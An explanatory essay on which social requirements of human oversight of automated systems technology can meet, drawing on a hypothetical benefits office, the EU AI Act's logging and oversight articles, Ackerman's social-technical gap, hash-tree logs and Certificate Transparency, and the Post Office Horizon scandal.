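# Which social requirements of human oversight can technology meet, and which still need people

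## What does human oversight ask of people and organisations?

Human oversight means supervising an automated system so that somebody recognises its failures and deals with them. The person who does this, the overseer, might be a radiologist who checks the scans that a program has marked as clear, or an engineer in a control room who watches over a fleet of driverless cars.

Policymakers favour human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents, in which he found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to leave room for human discretion. It also reports his main objection, that there is little evidence people can oversee these systems reliably. Overseers accept wrong outputs and override right ones. There is also a tension in expecting people to catch the errors of a system that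 was promoted as making fewer errors than they do.

Definitions of human oversight differ on how much work it includes. Sterz and colleagues define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically one with the authority to influence what the system does, and they exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes monitoring central. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and its outputs, and to intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. In their view, oversight works to the extent that it makes harms rarer and milder. They also expect several people to share the work, from the operator who watches single outputs to the developer who looks for drift over months. The wider definition fits real organisations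 better, since the person who notices an odd output is rarely the person who can get the system retrained.

Gaube and colleagues sketch oversight as an arrangement of a task, people, an organisation and technology, and of these they mark only the technology as optional. This follows from their definition. If oversight is by definition something humans do, no machine could ever replace it, and we would have learned nothing about machines. The question of what technology can take over gets a real answer only when we break the work into the separate things it needs. Many of these are social requirements, things that people ordinarily supply through their relations with one another, such as answering questions or agreeing who acts. (Mark Ackerman, a researcher on computer-supported cooperative work, calls the distance between such requirements and what engineers can build the social-technical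 gap.)

### One claim in a benefits office

In a hypothetical town, the benefits office uses a system that scores every housing claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of overpayment. The office suspends any claim above 80 until a caseworker has looked at it. In March, one claim scores 86 because the claimant's bank statement shows twice her usual wage. The suspension is a mistake, because she has earned nothing extra. Her employer missed the February payroll and paid both months together.

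To find this out, the office needs a *trustworthy record* of the score, the data that went into it, and who suspended the payment and when. If the claimant says she sent in her payslips and the office says she did not, somebody has to be able to settle the matter. The record only helps if a caseworker gives the file *attention and care*, which means reading the statement properly even with sixty other files waiting, and caring whether the answer is right. The office also needs *coordination*, because one of the caseworker's colleagues took a call about the late payroll on Tuesday and another handles suspensions. Without coordination, each of the three can reasonably assume that one of the others is handling the case.

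Somebody then has to work out what the doubled wage means. The figures on the statement are accurate, but the system's conclusion is wrong, which is obvious to anyone who knows that a large local employer had payroll trouble that month. Seeing this takes *judgement in context*, the ability to interpret an event using the circumstances, history and local norms that give it meaning for the people involved. The caseworker also needs the *power to intervene*. She must be able to lift the suspension before the rent falls due, without it counting against her.

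Suppose she is too late and the claimant falls into arrears. The office now owes the claimant an explanation from someone who can take questions, which is *giving an account*. It also owes the claimant *responsibility with redress*, which means an identifiable person or body bears the consequences of the mistake and puts the claimant back where she would have been without it.

One could divide these seven requirements differently (attention and care are arguably separate), but it matters more that any one can fail even when the other six are met. For example, an office might have flawless records and devoted staff, but nobody with permission to lift a suspension.

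### What the overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to serve that purpose reliably. *Causal power* means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. *Self-control* means she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. *Fitting intentions* means she wants what someone in her role ought to want. How much of each is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem.

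All four are conditions on a person, but they do not all depend on the person to the same degree.

| Condition | In the benefits office | What the person brings | What the organisation or the design of the system provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can lift the suspension | Skill with the controls | Authority, a control that works, time to use it |
| Epistemic access | She can tell that the score is doubtful and what would fix it | Knowledge of benefits work, conscientiousness | Training, legible data, a caseload that leaves time for checking |
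| Self-control | She can keep her mind on the file and act on her decision | Alertness, self-discipline | A job that is neither numbing nor exhausting |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to get the claim right | Motivation, good faith | Targets that do not pull the other way |

The organisation grants or withholds almost all of a person's causal power, and studies of override and review test how much that power achieves in practice. Knowledge comes from both the organisation and the person. Self-control and fitting intentions belong to the person, but an employer can undermine even these. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must also guard against unfairness, but can correct it only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper. A caseworker whose bonus depends on recovered overpayments would face the same conflict.

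They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer and mark which conditions each one usually affects. Five are features of technical design, such as intervention options and understandable outputs. They mark all five as affecting causal power or epistemic access, and none as affecting self-control or fitting intentions. They base the list on argument and earlier studies, not new measurements, and say that it is incomplete and that parts of the mapping still need empirical work. The list suggests where engineers have most to offer, but I would not treat it as proof that technology cannot affect a person's attention or motives.

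On this account, to be morally responsible for something is to meet the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the manager of the benefits office names the caseworker as responsible for wrongful suspensions but gives her no means of lifting them, she is not morally responsible for them, whatever her job description says, though Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may differ. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of arrangement as an illusion of human control.

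### To whom does anyone answer?

The four conditions describe one person and one system. They don't cover coordination or what the office owes the claimant, and they include accountability only insofar as it affects the overseer's state of mind. Sterz and colleagues expect that effect to be both helpful and harmful. Someone who knows that she will have to explain herself may pay closer attention, or she may stop overriding scores because every override means filing a report.

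In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or body whose conduct is in question, and the forum is the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a regulator, a court, a manager or an affected person. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

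In the example, the office is the actor and explains why it suspended the claim. The claimant asks why nobody rang her employer, and the office has to answer, though it may not have prepared for the question. An appeal tribunal judges whether the answer is good enough and can order the office to pay. The claimant and the tribunal are separate forums with different powers, since she can question the office but cannot compel it. Without questioning, the office's explanation would be only a published statement, and the office would be answering only out of courtesy if it faced no possible consequences.

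Imposing consequences on the actor also does not by itself repair the harm. If the caseworker were dismissed, the person harmed would still be behind on rent. Redress should therefore be a separate requirement.

### When a mechanism substitutes, supports or displaces

Four kinds of technical mechanism are common in oversight. A log is a time-ordered record of events, such as every score the system issued and every change to a claim. A monitor is a device or program that tracks activity and raises an alert, for instance when suspensions in one district double within a week. A sensor turns a physical condition into data, such as a card reader that records arrivals at the office door. An interface is what the overseer sees and operates, such as the screen that shows the score and the button that lifts a suspension.

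A mechanism's role in meeting a requirement can be tested by removing the person or relationship that used to meet it. If the requirement is still met, the mechanism substitutes for that person or relationship. If it is no longer met, but the mechanism had been helping people to meet it, the mechanism supports them. If the requirement only appears to be met, the mechanism displaces what was required, leaving only a sign of it.

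The office used to employ a clerk who wrote the time of arrival on each letter. An automatic timestamp on uploaded documents now substitutes for her in that narrow task. A screen that shows six months of income beside the score supports judgement by making the doubled wage easy to spot, but a caseworker still has to spot it. Suppose the office adds a compulsory box reading "I have reviewed this case". Caseworkers tick it in two seconds, and the monthly report shows that staff have reviewed every suspension. This displacement can be worse than having no box, because a manager who reads the report has no reason to look further.

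Oversight can be displaced without software. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that firms asked to show their oversight arrangements tend to point to an organisational chart. The evidence it would accept includes a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a route for escalation. Sterz and colleagues describe a related problem, pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

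The test applies to one requirement at a time, because the same log might substitute for a clerk's memory but displace an explanation to the claimant. It has to include a day when the system is wrong, since almost any arrangement looks adequate while the scores are right. It should also compare the new arrangement with what people actually did before. If the caseworkers never read the bank statements, removing the caseworkers loses less oversight than their job description would suggest.

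### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires both technology and people for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, these systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to three purposes, given in full in *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider (the firm that develops or sells the system) to monitor it once it is on the market, and letting the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. Article 19, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's text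 of *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a benefits office whose appeals take a year would presumably have to keep its logs for longer.

The people come in Articles 14 and 26. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

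- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system covered by Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

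Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in these articles. The fourth, fitting intentions, has no direct equivalent, though the Act's fines give firms a motive to comply. They also find a smaller gap, which is that Article 14 covers understanding the output but not the input. In the benefits office, the problem was the input. A caseworker who fully understood the score but never looked at the wage data would have upheld the suspension.

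For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act combines the two kinds of duty. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the log must identify them. This two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. The log can show whose names were recorded, but not how carefully they checked the match.

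As of October 2026, none of these four articles applies yet. The Union postponed them when it amended the Act in July, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems of Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product-safety laws of Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of the four articles, but it did change two related rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for product-related systems where other Union law protects people equally well. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level of it.

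The benefits office probably falls under Annex III, since *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists access to essential services among the annex's fields. Its deadline may still be later than 2027. As a public authority, the office has until 2 August 2030 if the scoring system was in use before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards.

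## Why do computer systems fall short of how people work together?

Under the AI Act, providers build the technical half of oversight and deployers find the people. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through computer systems, began asking in the 1980s whether two such halves can fit together. They looked at shared calendars, meeting software and chat, and many of those products worked as designed but still went unused.

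Ackerman (2000), in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, argues that human activity is flexible, nuanced and dependent on context, so a system that fully supported it would need the same qualities, and nobody knows how to build one. He calls this shortfall the social-technical gap, and he does not attribute it to a lack of effort or to engineers who misunderstand people.

### What the field had found

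Ackerman starts with a list of findings, headed a "biased summary". Several of them apply almost directly to oversight.

Ackerman cites Suchman and Wynn, who found in 1984 that much of office work consists of handling unusual cases. Few claimants are paid twice in one month by their employer, but a caseworker probably sees some unusual case every day. If the review form covers the standard case and has one box marked "other", most of the difficult cases will fall under "other".

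Roles at work change with circumstances. The colleague who took the call about the late payroll was the benefits office's expert on that employer for the week. Her job description doesn't include that role, so software that assigns files by job title would not send her the claim.

People learn from work they can see, as copilots do by watching pilots. But people also know that visible work invites criticism, so they become more formal and share less. A new caseworker could learn a lot from her colleagues' notes on past overrides, but if the manager reads them too, the notes will probably become shorter and more cautious.

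Information loses context when it passes from one group to another. Sometimes this helps, because it spares people details they don't need. The risk score of 86 is easy to pass on because it carries so little context, but each group interprets it differently. The developers see a statistical estimate, the office sees a reason to stop a payment, and the claimant sees an accusation.

Whether people use a system depends on their incentives. *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (Grudin, 1994) describes automatic meeting schedulers, which need everybody to keep an electronic calendar but mainly benefit the person who calls the meeting. The others didn't keep one, so the feature went unused. The paper also describes a work management system that, whenever an employee reported a "priority problem", prompted them to send progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. The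 system flagged the lack of reports to an administrator, who complained, so the employees wrote a program that opened their files from time to time and changed the dates. The files then passed the system's checks, but the information in the system was worthless, and the organisation eventually removed it.

These findings are old and come mostly from field studies of particular workplaces, and Ackerman says that not every CSCW researcher would accept all of them. In *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, Duckert and Bjørn rechecked Grudin's findings by observing two departments during 2023, one of about 20 people in a financial IT company and one of about 55 in an entertainment group. They still found a split between who does the work and who benefits. In meetings that mixed people in the room with people on screen, a few of those in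 the room did the extra work that let the others take part. Exceptions also persisted, though the researchers now describe them as constantly emerging, because people rearrange their places, tools and teams from day to day. Two firms are a small sample, but nothing observed there suggests that familiarity with the software solved these problems.

People inside an organisation who champion a new system and help colleagues adopt it can partly make up for its shortcomings. *FareShare* (2025) stresses the role of these people. It describes a tool that helped a labour union calculate lost wages for workers whose accounts a platform had deactivated.

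### A browser that guards a telephone number

Ackerman's main example is the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets technical standards for the web, was still developing when he wrote. P3P's designers wanted the browser to read sites' privacy policies for the user. Cranor, one of the designers, gives an estimate in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2013) of 244 hours a year for someone to read, just once, the policy of every site she visits.

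With P3P, a site publishes its privacy policy in a format that software can read, stating what data it collects, why, and who receives them. The user sets her preferences in the browser, which compares them with the policy on each visit and warns her only if they don't match. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) describes a shopper called Claudia who wants a warning whenever a site asks for her telephone number. She looks through an online catalogue without interruption until a message appears at the checkout, where she either accepts or cancels the order. Under early plans, browsers would also have negotiated with sites on the user's behalf and, once they had an agreement, handed over her data automatically.

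Claudia's rule is much cruder than the way people treat a telephone number. Ackerman follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that people care about releasing this piece of information to this person at this time. To match that, a system would need a setting for every combination of recipient and item. A user with 100 possible recipients and 20 pieces of information would face 2,000 settings, before accounting for the eight dimensions P3P then used to describe a site's practices.

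Grouping the recipients only partly solves this problem, because people make exceptions to their own groups. Ackerman could show his home number to colleagues and hide it from students, but then want to give it to a prized honours undergraduate for a consultation. In ordinary life he makes that exception without thinking about it, while in software he has to find the right menu, create the exception and, ideally, remember to undo it later. The groups aren't neutral either, because people disagree about which categories matter and which ones a designer may merge.

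He reports that the designers dropped two further dimensions, the consequences of sharing data and how long a site keeps it, as nearly intractable. But the 2006 specification has an element for each, so some version of both could be coded.

P3P's failure is weaker evidence for Ackerman than it looks, because bad incentives and absent enforcement could have caused it even if the interface had captured every nuance of Goffman's sociology. According to Cranor, the working group dropped negotiation because it was complex to implement, industry showed little interest, and it might not have benefited consumers. Internet Explorer and Netscape 7 read P3P policies, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. The working group closed in 2006 for lack of industry participation. *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (Carson, 2010) reports Cranor's finding that many sites used a common loophole to get round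 the browser's checks. The standard had no technical means of making a site keep its promises, as Cranor and colleagues state in the specification.

EPIC, an American privacy advocacy group, argued that nobody should have to negotiate over fair treatment of their data, because people who could not afford enough privacy would lose out. It wanted the same rules enforced for everyone. The argument also applies to oversight. A claimant who has a right to housing money gains little from a well-designed screen for disputing her score if nothing obliges the office to pay.

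### Nuance, flexibility and ambiguity

Ackerman derives three shortfalls from the example. One is that systems allow too little *nuance*. People draw fine distinctions using what they know of the history and the setting, while a system either lacks that knowledge or reduces the possibilities to a few states. In the benefits office, the system records a claim as "active" or "suspended", while the caseworker may think it is almost certainly fine and be waiting for the employer to ring back.

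Systems also allow too little *social flexibility*. People change roles as the situation changes, usually without announcing it, but software makes them declare the switch. A caseworker can change roles in a second by leaning over to help with a colleague's file, but if the system requires her to request access first, the colleague may guess instead of waiting.

Too little *ambiguity* is the least intuitive of the three. People often benefit from leaving it unclear which role they are playing or how much a remark matters. Aoki, in *Making Space for Stories*, studied what happens when someone doesn't answer a message and gives no reason. Uncertainty about whether a technical fault was the cause can change how people handle the silence. For instance, nobody has to take offence if the network might have failed. Similarly, a caseworker can say that a colleague's decision "looks a bit odd" and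 let him check it quietly, but a form that offers only "Error found: yes/no" forces her to accuse him or keep quiet.

This last shortfall can be useful in oversight, however, because some oversight tasks require people to be explicit. Ackerman's argument is based on privacy, where people have good reason to keep their options open. But a claimant whose rent is due needs to know exactly who has her file. Aoki also says that designers must balance ambiguity against clarity.

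### Is the gap real, and will it last?

Ackerman grants that designers of early systems didn't understand social life, but this doesn't fully explain why systems fall short. The Coordinator, a messaging system of the 1980s, became notorious for its explicit rules, which required users to respond to requests for action. Designers learned over time, as Ackerman did with his own Answer Garden, a system for sharing expertise. It at first divided people into those who asked and those who answered, but its successor let everyone do both. By the mid-1990s, technical papers discussed social flexibility with some sophistication, though their solutions still covered only part of the problem. One team recognized that people's informal rules are more flexible than software, yet its remedy required someone to write those rules in the programming language Lisp.

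This reply shows that ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, but not that the people who build today's risk scores have learned the same lessons. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) argue that ignorance and technical limits each explain some failures, but object that both explanations blame design and neglect what users do. Their evidence includes over 100 hours of observation at an English organisation that was introducing a machine-learning tool to prevent falls among older people, a review of 22 long-term studies, and workshops with 15 practitioners. In one of the reviewed studies, clinicians rarely saw the medical histories that a tool produced, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them, a problem that more nuanced software would not have solved. The objection is slightly unfair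 to Ackerman, whose findings include that people adapt systems in ways designers never expected, but he does leave this out when he explains the gap.

Ackerman also considers the objection that the right technology is about to arrive. Some people hoped that machine learning, models of the user, and neural networks would be flexible because they could learn. He concedes that he cannot disprove this, but argues that researchers had tried to bridge the gap for at least twenty years without success, so it is time to plan for it to last. Past failure is a fair reason to plan this way, but it is a poor predictor of what a new kind of machine can do. Language models are the obvious candidate for such a machine, because they can read a bank statement and a phone note together. Ackerman had hedged similarly in *Communication and Collaboration from a CSCW Perspective* (1997), where he described a tension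 between people's needs and the capabilities of "current" technologies.

The remaining objection is that people will adapt to the machine, so its limits don't matter. In the harsh version, people should become more rule-bound because that is efficient. Ackerman calls this view neo-Taylorism, after Frederick Taylor's scientific management. The gentler version is coevolution, in which people slowly reshape their tools and habits together. For example, sailors gained a map projection that simplified navigation calculations, and they changed how they worked.

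Ackerman agrees that coevolution will happen but worries that it will go unnoticed. His example, borrowed from the critic Neil Postman, is the numerical grading of student papers, which began at Cambridge in 1792. It is now so familiar that hardly anyone regards it as a technology, even when it leads people to overuse intelligence tests. Staff at a benefits office could likewise get so used to its risk score that "she's an 86" sounds like a fact about the claimant. This is a reason to watch how people adapt, but adaptation isn't always bad. A caseworker who has learned to write one line of explanation with each override has also adapted to a machine, and the office is arguably better off.

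More recent critics worry more about how people use the idea of the gap than about whether it exists. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, discuss the inflated social benefits that machine-learning researchers claim for their methods. If critics treat these claims as examples of the social-technical gap, they imply that a little more social input will fix the problem, and they leave the repair to whoever deploys the system. This warning is useful, although Ackerman never promised that more input would close the gap. A developer who sells an unreliable fraud score has made a false claim, and calling it a gap understates the fault. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly objects that people debate who should fill the gap and with what tools before they have worked out what filling it would mean.

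### Working around it

Ackerman wants CSCW to become what the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a science of the artificial, meaning a science of things people design. He thinks Simon was too optimistic and overlooked the possibility that designers might never be able to build some of the things they want to. In the meantime, Ackerman supports what he calls palliatives. One is to include future users in design so that they can block harmful features, as in the Scandinavian approach, which mandates trade union participation. Another is to teach engineers during their training what computers cannot do.

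For the design itself, he proposes *first-order approximations* and describes four of them. These are workable solutions to part of a specific problem, with known trade-offs.

The simplest approach is to support only some of the social requirements. Email, for example, drops much of the context of a conversation, which causes misunderstandings, yet it is among the most successful systems ever built. An oversight tool of this kind might alert a caseworker that a claim's score has passed 80 and list the inputs that raised it most. She would get no explanation of the doubled wage, but she would know where to start. However, a manager might mistake the alert for the whole review.

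Another approximation is to give people a channel to talk. When two people draw on a shared screen and their strokes collide, they can settle in a chat window which one to keep, so the software needs no theory of who has priority. In the benefits office, a comment thread on each suspended claim would let the colleague who took the payroll call say so. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) treats something like this as a requirement for AI, because interface design alone is not enough and users who cannot make sense of an output must be able to ask a human expert. But the computer can do little with what people write. It cannot reliably route the claim or update anyone's role from a casual remark, and somebody has to be there to answer.

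A new mechanism can sometimes substitute adequately for a social one. Control-room studies show that people like to know who else is around and use this to guide their work. A video link provides this information, but it also exposes everything their colleagues do. In 1996, Hudson and Smith addressed this by distorting the picture so that a viewer can tell somebody is in the room but not what she is doing. They did the same with sound, so that colleagues can hear that two people are talking but can't make out the words. An oversight tool could put a small mark on a claim while a caseworker has it open, without recording how long she takes or what she types. The mark would show that someone had the file open even if the whole team worked from home. It wouldn't show that she was reading it, since the mark would also be there if she opened the claim and went to lunch.

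The last approximation gives the user advice without acting for her or requiring her to act. For P3P, Ackerman and Cranor designed *privacy critics*, small programs that monitor what the user does and offer advice. One might check a database of complaints about a site, and another might detect that a site requests a combination of details that would identify her. There could be hundreds of critics, each with a narrow task, and the user could switch any of them off. A critic for the benefits office might point out that a wage is exactly double the usual amount and that no wage is recorded for the month before. The office's scoring system is not a critic, because it suspends the payment before anyone has checked the case.

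According to Ackerman, such advice serves as one more resource as long as users can judge its quality. Automation bias occurs when they can't or don't. A caseworker who accepts every warning has in effect delegated the decision to the system, whatever its designers intended.

Ackerman admits that these examples are not yet a method. He notes that earlier engineers also learned by trial and error. Roman builders turned stone columns into axles for oxen to pull, and at least one of them wound a single rope around the middle and found that the column kept rolling off the road. To make the trial and error systematic, Ackerman ends with questions. He asks when a system can successfully ignore nuance and context. An automatic timestamp on a benefits letter can, because the time of arrival does not depend on who wrote the letter or why. He also asks when a system can give people enough extra help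 to make up for the nuance and context it loses, whether designers can learn to tell when they are adding a benefit and when they are causing a loss, and which parts of the gap further research will close.

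## Can a log replace trust in someone's word about what happened?

A log records a whole sequence of events, much as an automatic timestamp records the arrival of a single letter, so it is a stronger candidate than most mechanisms to substitute for people. If a claimant says she sent in her payslips and the office says she didn't, a tribunal with no record has to decide whom to believe. With an ordinary log, the tribunal has to trust the log's administrator instead, because the administrator works for the office and can delete a line.

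In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) offer a good answer that assumes nobody trusts whoever runs the log. Auditors check the operator by demanding proof that particular events are still in the log and that its contents agree with what the auditors saw earlier.

### From a chain to a tree

Both proofs rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash.

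In a hash chain, the software hashes each entry together with the hash that came before it. Write H for the hash function, || for "joined to", and e1, e2, e3 for the entries:

- c1 = H(e1)
- c2 = H(c1 || e2)
- c3 = H(c2 || e3), and so on

If the office alters entry 3, c3 and every later hash change. Anyone who kept a copy of the last hash will see that it no longer matches. The office could recompute the whole chain in a moment, so the protection depends on someone outside the office holding that copy.

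Chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the claimant would have to work through nearly all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, the root. Suppose the benefits office logs eight events:

1. claim received
2. bank statement uploaded
3. payslips uploaded
4. score of 86 issued
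5. payment suspended
6. phone call about the payroll noted
7. file opened by a caseworker
8. suspension lifted

The tree looks like this, where h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 joined to h4, and so on:

```
                     root
              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
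    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The claimant has her own copy of entry 3, and she has the root from a source she trusts, perhaps a tribunal that receives it every evening. To prove that her entry is in the log, the office sends her three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then does the following:

1. She hashes her copy of entry 3, which gives h3.
2. She joins h3 to h4 and hashes the result, which gives h34.
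3. She joins h12 to h34 and hashes the result, which gives h1234.
4. She joins h1234 to h5678, hashes the result and compares it with the root.

If the two match, her entry is in the log, and she has confirmed this without seeing the other seven. This is called an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of sixteen entries needs four hashes and a log of about a million (2 to the power of 20) needs twenty.

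A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed the log's earlier entries. Suppose the tribunal received the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight entries, the office sends h5678, and the tribunal checks that h1234 and h5678 together give the new root. If the office had removed the payslips in the meantime, it could not produce a hash that passes this check.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental protocol of the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the precise definitions. It also puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each joined pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a joined pair as an entry.

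A log can replace trust in someone's word on the narrow question of whether anyone has changed the record since a certain date. A tribunal could get a reliable answer to that question without relying on the office's records clerk.

### Who reads the public log of certificates?

Web browsers already depend on such logs. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. A browser accepts certificates from any authority on its trusted list, so one bad authority can endanger users of any website. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates an authority has issued.

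A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not prevent wrongful issuance, and that the protocol does not cover what people do once they find it.

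A recent failure shows how much a log still leaves to people. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that internet address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at 1.1.1.1 to look up websites. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing. All twelve were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about this problem.

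Cloudflare still missed the certificates, partly because its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The company also had not switched on alerts for all its own domains, because it had too many routine certificates to review by hand and too little filtering. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025. Staff misjudged two reports sent through the company's official channel, and the investigation began only after a third appeared on a public mailing list. Three of the certificates had still not been revoked by then. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a filter that removes alerts about certificates the company manages itself, so that the unexpected ones stand out.

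Others had to act on the evidence in the log. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, blocked the certificates within about nine hours of hearing from Cloudflare, and Fina revoked those still outstanding the next morning. Browser makers can also impose a stronger sanction by no longer trusting an authority's certificates, which leaves it with little to sell. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that another authority, Entrust, issued after November 2024, because of doubts about its compliance with security standards.

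The case still supports using a log, because without it, people might never have learned of the certificates. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. But it calls the detection lucky, because most software that connects to this service doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left them out. Cloudflare also had no way to check Fina's claim that it had destroyed the private keys an attacker would need.

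### What the proofs leave open

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but no proof can show that every event was logged. Receipts help when the affected person is present. If the claimant gets a signed receipt for her payslips and the office later cannot prove that they are in the log, the receipt is evidence against the office. Under Certificate Transparency, many browsers reject unlogged certificates. The benefits office could similarly have its payment software refuse any suspension that lacks a receipt. However, this only works for actions that pass through the software, so it would not stop a manager from telling caseworkers in the corridor to leave suspensions alone until the end of the quarter.

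Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show them to different people, and that users have to treat the operator as a trusted third party until there is a way to detect this. In the example, the claimant's proof might match the root she received, while the tribunal holds the root of a different log that omits her payslips. They would discover this only by comparing roots.

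The tree also can't show whether an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If a caseworker records a phone call that never took place, the tree preserves the false entry unchanged.

Even a complete and truthful log doesn't establish what an entry means. Entry 4 proves that the system issued a score of 86, and a fuller log could prove that a doubled wage figure caused that score. Both facts would be correct even though the claimant earned nothing extra.

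### Horizon and the people it contradicted

The British Post Office and the courts trusted a false record over the people it contradicted. From 1999, Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to match the cash and stock in the branch to Horizon's figures. When there was a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster repay it. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself.

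Prosecutors used the accounting data to show that money was missing, and because subpostmasters were responsible for their branches, a shortfall also implicated them. The system's design made this worse. At the end of each trading period, subpostmasters had to declare that the accounts were correct before their branches could keep trading, and from 2005 Horizon gave them no way to register a dispute on screen. Some could not explain the balances, so they signed them off knowing they were wrong, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. Many pleaded guilty to try to avoid prison.

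A bug named after the Scottish town of Dalmellington shows what was wrong with the data. In 2015 a subpostmaster there transferred £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not respond, so the subpostmaster pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The expected amount was now £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. A hash tree would have protected all four entries from later changes, including the three false ones.

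The law made such records hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought this requirement served no useful purpose, partly because most computer errors are obvious or come from mistakes in the data people enter. Parliament repealed it, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A duplicated £8,000 transfer is neither kind of error, and a defendant who suspected one would need data to prove it.

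Fujitsu held that data in an archive of branch transactions. The Post Office could order extracts, but had to pay more if it exceeded a yearly limit in its contract. Subpostmasters could not order extracts, so for anything beyond the reports available in the branch, they had to ask the organisation that was accusing them. At her trial over a shortfall of about £74,000, Seema Misra argued that Horizon was at fault and that the Post Office had not disclosed enough for her to show it. The jury convicted her, and she was jailed in 2010. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew.

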